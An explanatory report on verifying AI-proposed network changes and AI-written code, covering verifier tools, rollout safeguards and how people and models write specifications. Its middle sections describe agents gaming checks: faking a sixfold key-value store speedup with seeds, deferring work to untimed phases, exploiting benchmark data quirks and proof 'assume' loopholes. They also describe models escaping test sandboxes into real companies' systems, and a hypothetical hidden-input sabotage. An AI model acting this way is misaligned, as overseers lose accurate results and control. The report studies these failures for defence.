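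The missing rule had no effect before the change, so nobody had noticed it. Hoyan found the problem because it simulated the routers' actual configurations. A check of the written plan would have passed, because the plan was correct.

Finally, the network can change after the check. A link may fail, or an engineer may log in to a router and fix something by hand. According to Brown and colleagues, changes outside the official process are common in most networks, so some companies run Batfish regularly on the live configurations as well as on proposed changes.

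### Software around a proof

Proofs about software depend on similar assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues tested three distributed systems that had machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to coordinate, for example to keep copies of the same data. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

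None of the bugs was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system for network and disk access. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. The study is old, but its results suggest testing verified software at the places where it meets something unverified.

Suppose a proof assumes that the network delivers each message at most once. The program receives the message "add 10 to the account" and adds 10. If the real network delivers the message twice, the program adds 20, even though the verified code behaves exactly as proved.

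Disks can break a proof's assumptions in a less obvious way. Suppose a bank's program moves 30 from an account with 100 to an account with 50. A crash halfway through must not lose the money, so the program uses a journal:

1. Write the new balances, 70 and 80, in the journal.
2. Tell the disk to save everything so far, and wait until it reports that it has.
3. Write "complete" in the journal, and wait for the disk to save that too.
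4. Update the accounts, then remove the word "complete".

After a crash, the program looks for the word "complete". If it is there, the program copies the balances from the journal to the accounts. Otherwise, it ignores the journal. One can consider a crash at every possible moment and prove that the two accounts always add up to 150 after the program recovers.

But some disks report data as saved while it is still in temporary memory, and may later save it in a different order. If the power fails after the disk saves "complete" but before it saves the new balances, the journal may still contain figures from an earlier transfer. The program will find "complete" and copy the old figures into the accounts.

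The proof is valid, but it assumes a disk that behaves differently from the bank's. The programmer could model a less reliable disk and add a checksum, a number calculated from the journal's contents, to detect the incomplete entry. However, no program can keep data safe on a disk that might lose anything at any time, so every proof of this kind has to assume something about the disk.

### Where the gap is narrow

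Pure mathematics has almost no model gap, as Krentsel and colleagues point out. The gap is also fairly narrow for a program, such as a sorting function, that only turns one piece of data into another. Such a program depends on a compiler, a processor and some supporting software, but their designers publish how they should behave, and a mistake in them would show up in many other programs. Some mistakes still survive, like the one in Lean's runtime that lean-zip's proofs could not cover. Verifying programs that store data or communicate with other computers requires more assumptions, and Fonseca and colleagues found that these are often wrong.

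The gap between the checked model and the running system is much wider for networks, even though people designed every part of them. Manufacturers don't publish all the rules their routers follow, other companies can announce new routes at any time, and operators may not know the exact state of their own equipment. Ye and colleagues say complete public specifications of router behavior would help, but these would solve only part of the problem.

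Physical systems are usually even harder to model accurately. A chemical reaction or a human body has no manufacturer to explain how it behaves, and sensors may also be wrong. A narrow, well-understood system, such as the heated tank with cautious limits, can be an exception as long as its contents stay the same.

### Checking before a change with Aether

*Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built by engineers at Cisco and the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom, in which five AI agents test a network change before it goes live. The agents read the purpose of the change, work out what it might affect, and write and run a test plan. They run the tests on a "digital twin". That term often means a running copy of a system, but Aether's twin is currently a database of the network's state combined with Batfish and other analysis tools, including traffic simulators. Emulation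 is only planned, so the twin can reproduce any mistake in Batfish's models.

In eight invented scenarios, Aether blocked 94% of the faulty changes, but only 64% of the changes it blocked were faulty. Because the tests used equal numbers of faulty and correct changes, Aether must also have blocked roughly half of the correct ones. It did worst on a fault in a backup path, which it caught 60% of the time.

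Auge and colleagues also recreated two past incidents from a large internet provider on a laboratory network of 25 routers. In one, a new router had advertised a route to a large block of addresses without having routes to all the smaller blocks inside it, and half the traffic disappeared. A simple connection test could easily have missed the fault by checking only a route that worked. Aether's agents took the purpose of the change into account and tested the specific routes involved. They rejected the faulty change every time in both incidents.

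This is good evidence that agents can choose useful tests, but Auge and colleagues did not compare the twin with a live network, so it doesn't show that the two match.

Aether handles one way a check can go out of date. It tests each proposed change on a snapshot of the network. If another change to the same part of the network goes live in the meantime, Aether has to update the snapshot and test again. A person makes the final decision.

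### Checking afterwards with EvidenceNet

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, which checks the routers after the change instead of predicting what they will do. It is designed for networks where no single agent has access to everything. In the prototype, each agent can configure and observe only one router, which limits the damage an agent can do but also means that no agent can see whether the whole change worked.

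The process has four steps:

1. A coordinating agent divides the task, and each router's agent proposes commands. Ordinary software blocks any command meant for a different router.
2. After the change, the software runs a fixed list of queries, called the completion contract. For example, if two routers should be neighbours, it asks each one whether it can see the other. The agents cannot edit the list.
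3. The software records each answer with its source, the command that produced it and the number of the current "epoch". Every successful configuration command starts a new epoch, which makes all earlier answers out of date.
4. The software declares the task complete only if every answer is current, comes from the right router and meets its condition. A language model also reads the evidence. It can reject the result, but it cannot overrule a failed check.

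Zhang and colleagues tested EvidenceNet on small networks that ran real routing software. A separate evaluator judged that 32 of 45 attempts at three kinds of task succeeded. EvidenceNet accepted all 32 and rejected the other 13. A simpler method that saw only the agents' commands and their immediate results accepted none of the 45, because a router can accept a command without the network behaving as intended. The test shows that a verifier has to check the network after the commands run, but it does not compare EvidenceNet with other tools that also do this check.

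The researchers then tampered with the evidence in 27 cases, so that the answers looked right but came from the wrong router, belonged to a different record, or dated from before a fault. A method that read only the content of the answers accepted all 27, including nine in which the network was broken. EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected all 27 and accepted nine untampered cases. The language model did not affect any of these decisions.

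The researchers also tested whether language models could catch defects that the fixed rules did not cover. They altered 24 sets of evidence to include such defects. For example, some contained an observation that a later one contradicted, and others presented a monitoring summary as a router's own output. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each read every set three times and accepted all 24. A simple program caught all of them, but the researchers had written it for these particular defects. More capable models might do better, but the result is a good reason to turn every known defect into a fixed rule and not to count a model's approval as independent evidence.

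EvidenceNet also lets agents attempt one round of repairs. The researchers introduced three faults, each on a single router, and tested each one three times. The agents fixed the network in all nine attempts, and it stayed broken without repairs. But every repair sent commands to all three routers when only one needed them. Some of these commands may have changed nothing, though unnecessary changes could cause new problems on a large network.

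EvidenceNet still relies on the routers' own reports, so it will accept a hacked router's false report that everything is fine. It also misses changes that bypass its own software. Because it queries the routers one after another, the network may change between the first answer and the last. A missing query leaves a gap in the check, just as a missing line in a specification does. The prototype has neither staged deployment nor rollback, so it stops if the repair fails.

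### Rollout, monitoring and rollback

A staged rollout applies a change to a few machines before the rest. This can reveal that the checked model is wrong even when no one knows what the error is, which is why CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules in stages. It works best when the first machines resemble the others.

Alibaba's operators planned to change the preference number for manually set routes from 1 to 150 on hundreds of routers. A router choosing between different kinds of route uses the one with the lowest number. On two old routers, routes from other networks had the number 30, so the change would have disabled the manual routes there. If the operators had tested the change on ten routers chosen at random from 200, they would have had about a 10% chance of including either of those two. The verifier Hoyan checked all the routers and found the problem before the change was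 made.

Monitoring can catch problems that both the verifier and the early stages miss. After some changes, Alibaba's operators run Hoyan again and compare its predictions with the live network. If the two differ, either the model or a router is wrong, and the operators can undo the change while they find out which. Yuan and colleagues say this works only because the simulation now takes minutes. Checking a change partway through, when some routers still have the old configuration, is only planned so far.

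Rollback also helps when the specification is wrong. An Alibaba operator once described the intended effects of a change correctly but forgot to add that all other routes should stay the same. Hoyan passed the change, but it affected other routes and the operators had to roll it back. Hoyan's developers now add that requirement by default in some cases.

These safeguards are most useful if an AI agent cannot switch them off. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends that language models propose changes while separate systems handle permissions, verification, execution and rollback.

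Rollback cannot recover lost packets or make a leaked password secret again. It also needs a working connection to the machine, which Facebook's engineers lacked during the 2021 outage. Some routers avoid this problem by automatically restoring the old configuration unless an engineer confirms the new one within a few minutes.

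## What changes when the agent searches for anything that passes

The faults in the last section were accidents, since no manufacturer designed its routers to make Hoyan's predictions wrong. But when an AI agent revises a proposal until a verifier accepts it, each rejection gives the agent information about what the verifier accepts, and the agent may settle on a faulty proposal because the fault helps the proposal pass.

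### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose 90% of the changes submitted to a check are good, and the check passes every good change and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it passes 900 good ones and 5 bad ones, so about 0.55% of the changes it passes are bad, a rate many companies would be happy with.

That calculation gives each bad change one try. Suppose instead that an agent cannot find a good solution and submits 50 different bad ones. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the agent does this for all 100 of the bad changes, about 92 get through, and the share of accepted changes that are bad rises from 0.55% to 9.3%, even though the check is as strict as before.

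| Chance that one bad proposal passes | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 63% |
| 0 (sound verifier) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real attempts are not independent. Fifty near-copies of one bad program give the agent few extra chances, because a test that catches one copy will usually catch the rest. But an agent that learns from the error messages can do better than chance. Krentsel and colleagues point out that the agent learns more about what the evaluator rewards from every failure and benchmark score, so later versions fit the evaluator more closely than they fit what people want. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as when a cleaning robot that earns points for the dust it collects tips the dust out and sweeps it up again.

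One defence is a final check that the agent has never seen. If that check also passes 5% of bad programs, for reasons unrelated to the first check's, the 92% falls to 4.6%. The benefit disappears if the agent can keep retrying the final check, or if both checks miss the same faults.

As the last row of the table shows, a sound verifier without bugs rejects every program that breaks the specification, no matter how many attempts the agent makes. But the agent can still find a program that satisfies the specification and is bad in some other way, so the search shifts failures to whatever the specification leaves out.

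### How the key-value store became six times faster

The key-value store from the start of this report came from Jitskit, a system that Liu, Krentsel and colleagues built and describe in *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026). In Jitskit, AI agents write a store for a particular workload, measure its speed and revise it over many rounds. After about 12 rounds without progress, throughput suddenly rose sixfold. A surprised reviewer read the code and found a random number generator in the part that was supposed to read stored values.

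The program stored only seeds, which took up 16 bytes per key, and regenerated the benchmark's predictable values from them. In one of the project's typical workloads, 250 million values of 100 bytes each take up 25 gigabytes, but the program may use only 8 gigabytes of memory. The seeds take up 4 gigabytes, so the program can keep them all in memory and avoid the much slower disk.

Liu and colleagues had chosen key-value stores partly because correctness is easy to state. A read must return the last value written. Proving this rule for every possible value would have ruled out the trick. There are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-byte values and only 2¹²⁸ possible seeds, so nearly all values have no seed that produces them, but the tests used only values that have one.

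Unpredictable values prevent this trick, but the agents found others. In a recorded workload from Meta, the keys were whole numbers with few gaps. Stores normally use a hash function to spread keys across numbered slots, and have some way to handle collisions, where two keys land in the same slot. The agent's program instead chose the slot by taking the remainder after dividing the key by the number of slots, and did not handle collisions. With eight slots and the keys 0 to 7, every key gets its own slot. If a client then adds key 11, it lands in slot 3 with key 3, and the store silently returns wrong results.

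Liu and colleagues add that the same design would be a legitimate optimisation if the store's owner expected only such keys and wrote that into the specification.

Other tricks do not affect the returned values. In one test, an agent postponed updating its index until the benchmark's validation phase, which was not timed. Even a proof that every read returned the right value would not have exposed this, because it was the measured speed that was misleading.

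### GenDB-V

In *GenDB-V*, a database project from Cornell, Lao and Trummer (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents write a program for each of the 22 query templates in TPC-H, a standard database benchmark. The agents first searched for the fastest design with verification switched off, then used Verus to prove that the fastest program gives a permitted answer for every database that fits the declared types and rules. Ordinary software generated the theorems from the queries, and the agents could not edit them.

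Thomas Neumann, who develops the rival database engine Umbra, read the resulting code. His post, Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), shows that the agents had used their knowledge of the public program that generates TPC-H's data. That program numbers orders in an odd way: 1 to 7, then 32 to 39, then 64 to 71, and so on. With rows counted from 0, order k is therefore in this row, where the division rounds down:

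8 × (k ÷ 32) + (remainder of k ÷ 32) − 1

For order 33, this gives 8 + 1 − 1, or row 8. The code for one query used the formula to jump straight to the right row, so matching orders with other data took very little computation.

The code then checks that row 8 contains order 33. If it doesn't, the code uses a much slower search. The proof covers both cases, so the answer is always right. But if someone deletes the first order, all the later ones move up a row and every guess about their positions is wrong. Neumann expects deleting a single row could make performance collapse. This never happens with the official data, so the slow search did not affect the reported speed.

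Jiale Lao replied below the post that GenDB-V is meant to specialise in one customer's data, and that a failed guess never silently produces a wrong answer. But Lao agreed that the row formula was unfair because it exploited "an accident of the generator". A program should rely only on properties that its own storage creates, or that the customer declares and the system checks. Liu and colleagues made almost the same distinction for key-value stores. In both cases, whether the code counts as a hack depends on what somebody has declared about the data.

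In a revised version of the paper, Lao and Trummer measured how badly the original programs handled other data, and added a step to repair them. An agent lists the properties of the data that aren't guaranteed, such as row order. It then builds valid databases without those properties, and revises the code and its proof until the program handles them. In the table, a run counts as very slow if it hit the time limit, or if it took more than a second and more than ten times as long as the fastest system.

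| Databases | Runs | Very slow before the repair | Very slow after | Total time before | Total time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one the agents had optimised for | 198 | 0 | 0 | 165 s | 182 s |
| Built by the agents to expose weaknesses | 750 | 595 | 0 | 31,250 s | 213 s |
| Built separately and never shown to the agents | 5,060 | 1,215 | 0 | 13,827 s | 141 s |

The last row is the best evidence that the repair worked, because the agents could have fitted their code to the databases in the second row. The repaired programs are still slow on some valid databases. For example, a discount of minus a trillion makes one query run very slowly, which Lao and Trummer accept because no realistic database would contain such a discount.

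Lao and Trummer also tested Bespoke OLAP, a system that used the same AI model but checked its programs only with tests. It gave wrong answers for 16 of 28 query templates. One program could not handle an order with more than 64 lines, and several computed sums that overflowed 32-bit numbers. Lao and Trummer found most of these errors by reading the code and building databases to break it, some of them strange, with negative fiscal years. But one program also failed on the original data, returning only 21 of the 22 correct rows for a query about a currency that had not appeared during development.

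Agents in both projects exploited regularities in the benchmark data. Some of the programs that only had to pass tests gave wrong answers. Where proofs were required, the exploits could only harm speed, which the theorems did not cover.

### Assumptions that silence the verifier

An agent with a failing proof can fix the program or look for a better proof. It can also use Verus's `assume` to skip the proof, which is often much less work. For example, if Verus cannot prove that a total fits into 64 bits, the agent can add the line `assume(total < limit)`, and Verus will report no errors.

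GenDB-V rejects any program that contains `assume`. An agent could try to put the same assumption into a function's precondition, a condition that must hold whenever the function is called. Verus would then accept the function but require every caller to prove the condition. The agent could add the precondition to those callers too, which would move the requirement up to their own callers. But the top-level function is fixed and has no such precondition, so the proof would fail there.

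A less obvious loophole comes from letting agents design the storage. The agents themselves define what it means for some stored data to "represent" a database, and the theorem about queries applies only to stored data that does. Lao and Trummer require two further theorems to prevent abuse:

- **Storage built from any valid database must represent that database.** Otherwise, an agent could define "represent" so that nothing ever qualified, and the query theorem would be trivially true.
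- **The same stored data cannot represent two different databases.** Otherwise, an agent could throw the data away, keep only the answers to the benchmark's queries, and say that the answers represented every database that produces them.

An agent could still satisfy both theorems by storing the answers alongside the data. Lao and Trummer prohibited this with a separate rule and enforced it by inspecting the code. They found no violations, but Neumann objects to what the rule allowed. When agents designed the storage too, GenDB-V was 22 times as fast as Umbra on TPC-H. On Neumann's machine, Umbra takes about 540 milliseconds to answer all the queries on a smaller version of the benchmark, and moving the necessary data through memory takes about 280 milliseconds. An engine that processes the same data could therefore be at most about twice as fast as Umbra.

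According to Database Architects, most of the gain came from work done in advance. For example, the storage listed suppliers sorted by account balance, which made one query trivial. Lao and Trummer consider such a list a legitimate index because it contains no answers. This disagreement is about what a fair comparison should measure, which no proof can settle.

### How often models game a check

Liu and colleagues also ran Claude Code, with Opus 4.7, on their 18 key-value store specifications without Jitskit's safeguards. They report reward hacking on at least four of the 18, or 22%. For example, one program cut values short to fit a fixed space, and another stored only part of the data and recalculated the rest. But the agent had to make each program as fast as possible and got 50 rounds of feedback, so the rate could be much lower in ordinary programming. Newer models may also behave differently.

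Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, in which 7.8% of the solutions counted as correct failed the developers' own tests. Honest mistakes could account for all of these false acceptances.

*The engine knew the row numbers* (Foma, 2026), a blog post by an AI agent, mentions a leaderboard whose organisers found 322 trials in which an agent had downloaded the solution or the tests. The rules had not forbidden this, so the organisers added a rule and reran the tasks offline. The post does not give the total number of trials, so the rate is unknown.

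These figures don't measure whether training a model against a verifier makes it more likely to game one. There is reason to expect this, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely. If a bad program passes one time in 20, training can teach the model to produce that kind of program more often. A sound verifier would never reward a program that breaks the specification, but it could reward one that exploits an omission in the specification. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after training on tasks with known loopholes.

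### Honest errors, reward hacking and sabotage

Unlike a reward hack, an honest error passes by luck and does not improve the agent's score. A saboteur wants the harm itself, regardless of the score, and will probably try to hide it.

Removing the advantage that an error gives often shows whether it was an honest mistake or a reward hack. If the benchmark for the key-value store uses unpredictable values, the sixfold gain disappears, which shows that the gain came from the fault. The 32-bit sums in Bespoke OLAP are harder to classify. They may have survived the search because they were faster, but human programmers also make this mistake without gaining anything from it.

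Identifying sabotage requires evidence about motives, and some of that evidence is in what agents write. Foma's post quotes a comment in GenDB-V's code that names the data generator and gives the row formula. An agent that wanted to hide the trick would be unlikely to document it. In one Jitskit run, an agent stopped trying new designs at round 22 of 50 but kept producing "iterations", which could look like deliberate underperformance. But according to its reasoning log, every big change had made the program slower, broken it or run out of time, so the agent kept the best version it had. A deceptive agent could, however, write misleading comments or logs.

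Even detailed records can leave room for disagreement. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Krentsel and colleagues class this as reward hacking because the answers would have raised the model's score.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been wrongly told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic first called this "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. By September, it had disclosed a fourth case and, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt at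 concealment.

The methods that exposed these cases could easily miss sabotage, though none of the cases is evidence of it. A reward hack often produces a surprisingly good score, which gives people a reason to read the code. A sabotaged program can have an ordinary score and behave normally except on one secret 64-bit input. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of including that input. An agent that knew the tests could choose an input that none of them used, so it would not need 50 attempts.

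A sound verifier would reject the program on the first attempt, as long as the specification covered what the program does with that input.

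## Whether incomplete specifications can be made good enough

People rarely think of every requirement in advance, but they can often tell that a result is wrong when they see it. One way to improve a specification is therefore to show the user a case it doesn't cover and ask what should happen.

### Asking about one packet at a time

In the branch office example, an engineer wants to give the office access to some servers, and the router's access list already blocks all remote logins. The request doesn't settle whether people in the branch office may log in.

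*Tackling Ambiguity in User Intent for LLM-based Network Configuration Synthesis* (Mondal, Bjørner and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype called Clarify that asks the user about ambiguous intent. GPT-4 writes the new rule without seeing the existing list of rules. It also writes a short formal specification of the new rule. The user reads the specification, and Batfish checks the rule against it. Clarify then has to work out where in the list the rule belongs.

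The new rule's position can matter only if some packet matches both it and an existing rule. Clarify uses Batfish to find a case where two positions give different outcomes, then shows the user both outcomes. For the branch office, it could ask whether a packet from 10.2.7.5 to port 22 should get through. If the user says yes, the rule goes at the top of the list; otherwise it goes at the bottom.

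The number of questions grows slowly as the list gets longer. If the new rule overlaps with seven existing ones, it has eight possible positions. The algorithm asks about the middle rule first, and each answer halves the remaining positions, so three questions are enough. For 100 overlapping rules, seven questions are enough.

This works only if the new rule can do everything the engineer wants from a single position in the list. Suppose the list blocks all logins and, further down, blocks an infected machine in the branch office. The engineer wants to allow logins from the office but keep that machine blocked, and no single position does both. If the algorithm asks about logins first and the engineer says yes, it puts the rule at the top and gives the infected machine access without asking another question.

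Mondal and colleagues also measured how common overlaps are. In a large cloud provider's network, 69 of the 237 access lists they examined had overlaps, and 48 of those had more than 20. In a university network, 37.7% of 11,088 lists had at least one pair of overlapping rules with opposite actions, though about half of those lists had only simple exceptions to a broader rule.

The test of Clarify was much smaller. Clarify built 14 lists of routing rules for three routers in an invented network, using 33 calls to GPT-4 and asking the user 17 questions. GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly the first time. But the prototype can only add a new rule at the top or bottom of a list, and cannot change or delete existing rules. Mondal and colleagues call it a toy demonstration, and they did not test whether working engineers answer the questions correctly.

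The same idea works for programs. If a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list, then given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both and return 1, 3, 4. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, in which a language model writes several candidate programs. TiCoder finds an input on which they disagree, asks the user whether a particular answer is right, and discards the candidates that the user's reply rules out. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%.

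TiCoder generates its questions from disagreements between the candidates. If every candidate pays out a $4,000 refund without asking anyone, TiCoder has no basis for a question about it.

### Specifying only the difference

Batfish can check that an edit to an access list has no side effects, as in the example of the mistyped "/26". *Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents Rela, a tool that does something similar for traffic paths across a whole network. The engineer describes what should change, and Rela compares the paths before and after to check that this change happened and that nothing else changed.

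Their main example comes from a large cloud provider, whose engineers wanted to stop traffic between regions A and D from passing through region B. In outline, the specification is:

```
Traffic from A to D:  takes the new path A1, A2, A3, D1
All other traffic:    takes the same path as before
```

The full specification takes about ten lines, although the network has more than a thousand routers and about a million classes of traffic. A specification of the new network alone would have to list the current path of every class to give the same guarantee.

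The engineers first made this change without Rela, and it took them four attempts over three weeks. The first attempt had no effect on the traffic they wanted to move, because routers in region B had a setting that made other routers prefer their route. The second attempt moved the traffic, but a typing error diverted other traffic too. The engineers checked 46 groups of changed paths and found the diverted traffic, but missed that the traffic they had meant to move was still detouring through region B. When Xu and colleagues ran Rela on the same attempt, it reported both faults.

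They then wrote specifications for all the high-risk changes that the provider had reviewed over about seven months. Rela could fully express the intended effect on traffic for 97% of the changes, and 93% needed fewer than ten terms. Half needed only one term, because those changes were not supposed to affect traffic.

Requiring that nothing else changes works well when an AI agent proposes a change, because the check catches side effects that nobody thought to forbid. But this requirement is sometimes too strict. On the engineers' first attempt, Rela reported 17 groups of traffic whose paths had changed, all because of harmless side effects or faults in the simulation. Xu and colleagues added a clause to allow such changes. An agent that could write these clauses could exempt its own harmful changes from the check, so a person should approve any such clause. The figures on specification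 length leave out these clauses, so real specifications may be longer.

The demand is wrong if the old behaviour was bad. If a network already lets outsiders reach a private server, a specification that preserves all other paths also preserves that access, and an agent that blocks it will fail the check. Lahiri lists change requests among the open problems. A request to fix a bug requires some behaviour to change, but it may be unclear which. For example, if a shop's program has been rounding prices wrongly, the owner may or may not want it to correct old invoices.

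Rela also compares only the paths that traffic takes in the simulated network, so an agent could break a backup route and still pass the check. A quarter of the provider's changes were also meant to do things these specifications did not cover, such as add backup routes.

### Testing the specification

Lahiri points out that only the user can settle whether a specification is right, but simple tests can expose many faults before anyone writes the program. For example, a tester can check that the specification accepts an input paired with a known correct output and rejects the same input paired with an altered output.

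GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], it accepts the correct result, [2, 3], but it also accepts an empty list. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass. The specification should also have required the result to include every element that is in both lists.

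Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, test both the inputs and the outputs that a specification allows. One of their examples is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or returns −1 if the number is missing:

| What the specification must do | Test case | Faulty specification that fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a valid input | The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Every number must be larger than the one before |
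| Reject an invalid input | The list 3, 2, 3 | The list only has to have the right length |
| Accept a correct output | −1, when looking for 24 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The output must be a position in the list |
| Reject a wrong output | 3, when looking for 20 in the same list | Any position that contains a 20 will do |

The faults in the top and bottom rows are the most dangerous, because they can let a wrong program pass. For example, a verifier written for numbers that always increase will not check what the program does with repeated numbers. The faults in the middle rows are more likely to make a correct program fail, which somebody will probably notice.

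A verifier can also check a specification for triviality by trying to prove that no input satisfies its assumptions or that every output satisfies its requirements. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on 7,081 model-written specifications for programs that Verus had accepted. Only 104 were trivial, so the check is useful, but most faults are less obvious.

One experiment measured how much the example tests miss by making small changes, such as deleting a requirement, to specifications that matched a reference. The tests caught 391 of the 394 changes that wrongly excluded valid inputs, but only 334 of the 415 that loosened the requirements on the output. About a fifth of the loosened specifications could therefore have passed, even though the tests included wrong outputs that the specifications were supposed to reject.

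### How well models write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues had AI models write specifications for 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Contestants there try to break each other's programs with awkward inputs, which gave the researchers many realistic wrong outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the researchers had tested only what a specification must accept, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6%.

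Writing the program was often easier than specifying it. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could solve 153 of 187 problems in Python even though it had written a faulty specification for each. It also missed many of its own errors, approving 49 of the 191 faulty specifications it was asked to review. Each model had a budget of only $2.50 per problem, and newer models would probably do better.

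In the *VerusEval* study, only 42.3% of the specifications passed all three checks: a triviality check, example tests and a comparison with a reference specification. One failing specification, for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. If the shortest list had one element, the specification would accept a list containing only 9, even if that list wasn't in the collection.

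The 42.3% figure makes the models look worse than they were. More than half of the failed specifications failed only because Verus could not prove that they matched the reference, so they may have been correct. The example tests, which are firmer evidence, rejected 23.6%. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o.

Some of the references were faulty too. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 that looked suspicious, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest number in a list, did not require the result to be in the list. Eleven specifications from five models included that requirement, and ten of them matched the reference once the researchers added it. Models can therefore help people find omissions in specifications assumed to be correct.

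A model may also change the meaning of a request while translating it. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from a study that deliberately gave AI translators wrong steps. The step was "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). One translator, Kimina, turned it into a Lean theorem that required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false step becomes provable.

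*FaithformBench* (2026) reports that all the specialised translators it tested often replaced wrong statements with correct or provable ones, while general-purpose models did so much less. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system that helps students write proofs. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the AI had silently corrected a student's small slip. A user who asks for the wrong thing may never find out, because the specification no longer contains the mistake.

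### How well people spot a faulty specification

De Moura and Miranda's argument depends on people being able to read a specification and judge it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers. Each programmer saw ten short functions and judged whether an AI-written assertion about each function's result was correct. They accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is no better than chance. They were about equally confident in both cases.

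One example shows why this is hard. A function should return "true" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The AI's assertion requires that whenever the function returns "true", the list contains two *different* numbers that are close enough. This looks right, but it has two faults:

- If the list is 3, 3, the correct answer is "true", but the assertion rejects it because the two numbers are equal.
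- It requires nothing when the function returns "false", so a function that always returned "false" would pass.

Explanations in plain English did not help overall. People were less accurate with bad explanations than with good ones, and more confident than with no explanation.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found much the same with specifications for robots playing capture the flag. They asked 62 people whether every plan that satisfied a specification would win the game, and the answers were right 45% of the time. People tended to approve specifications, and when a specification allowed the robots to lose, people's answers were wrong more often than right. Those who knew formal methods did better but were often overconfident. The format, whether a formula, indented English text or a decision tree, made no significant difference.

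Most of these participants were not experts, and an engineer who knows a system well might do better. Still, the results are a reason to distrust user ratings of specifications. In *SpecSyn* (2026), readers rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones, but this shows only that the AI-written ones looked convincing.

The contrast with TiCoder suggests a better way to review. Its users only had to decide whether a particular answer was right, without reading a formula. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly, but some errors are much easier to see in an example. If the specification for "a shortest list from this collection" accepts a list that is not in the collection, a reviewer can recognize the error from that list more easily than by noticing the missing clause.

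### Explaining why a configuration passed

Suppose a company must not announce private routes in 10.0.0.0/16 to outsiders. A filter that blocks all of 10.0.0.0/8 also blocks 255 other address ranges of the same size, including some that the company needs. The verifier passes both this filter and one that blocks only 10.0.0.0/16, because both satisfy the requirement.

Zhang and colleagues built SpecLens, which shows engineers what each setting contributes to passing a check. It replaces one setting with an unknown, keeps the rest of the configuration fixed, and uses a solver to find which values would preserve the network's current routes. For the filter, it shows that the setting has to cover 10.0.0.0/16, and an engineer can then see that the actual setting covers far more. In tests on the Internet2 configuration, only about 2% of the settings mattered for a given destination, so engineers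 would also know which ones to inspect.

In a study, 15 network operators and 8 graduate students had to identify which proposed edits were safe. They were 52% more accurate with SpecLens's explanations than without, but the improvement was statistically significant only on the two harder tasks of the four. The students improved much more than the operators.

Participants could also use ordinary AI assistants. One operator asked an assistant about a line of the configuration, and it correctly explained what the line did. But it didn't mention that something further on depended on that line, and the operator approved an unsafe edit.

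SpecLens analyzes one location at a time unless someone asks for a joint explanation, and two edits that are each safe alone can cause a fault together. It also requires an existing specification. It can show an engineer that a filter blocks more than necessary, but the engineer has to know which of the blocked routes the company needs.

### When one model writes both the specification and the code

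A model that misunderstands a request can write the misunderstanding into the specification and then write a program that satisfies it. The verifier will pass the program. Tolmach and Klaus add that an agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving instead of finding the bug. In such cases, people have to trust the model's specification instead of its code.

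Seeing the code first can make a model's specification worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement together with a faulty program. Most of the resulting specifications rejected the faulty program. Among those that accepted it, more were wrong because the program had misled the model than were merely too weak. On two groups of programs, GPT-5.4 mini wrote 38 specifications of the first kind and 25 of the second.

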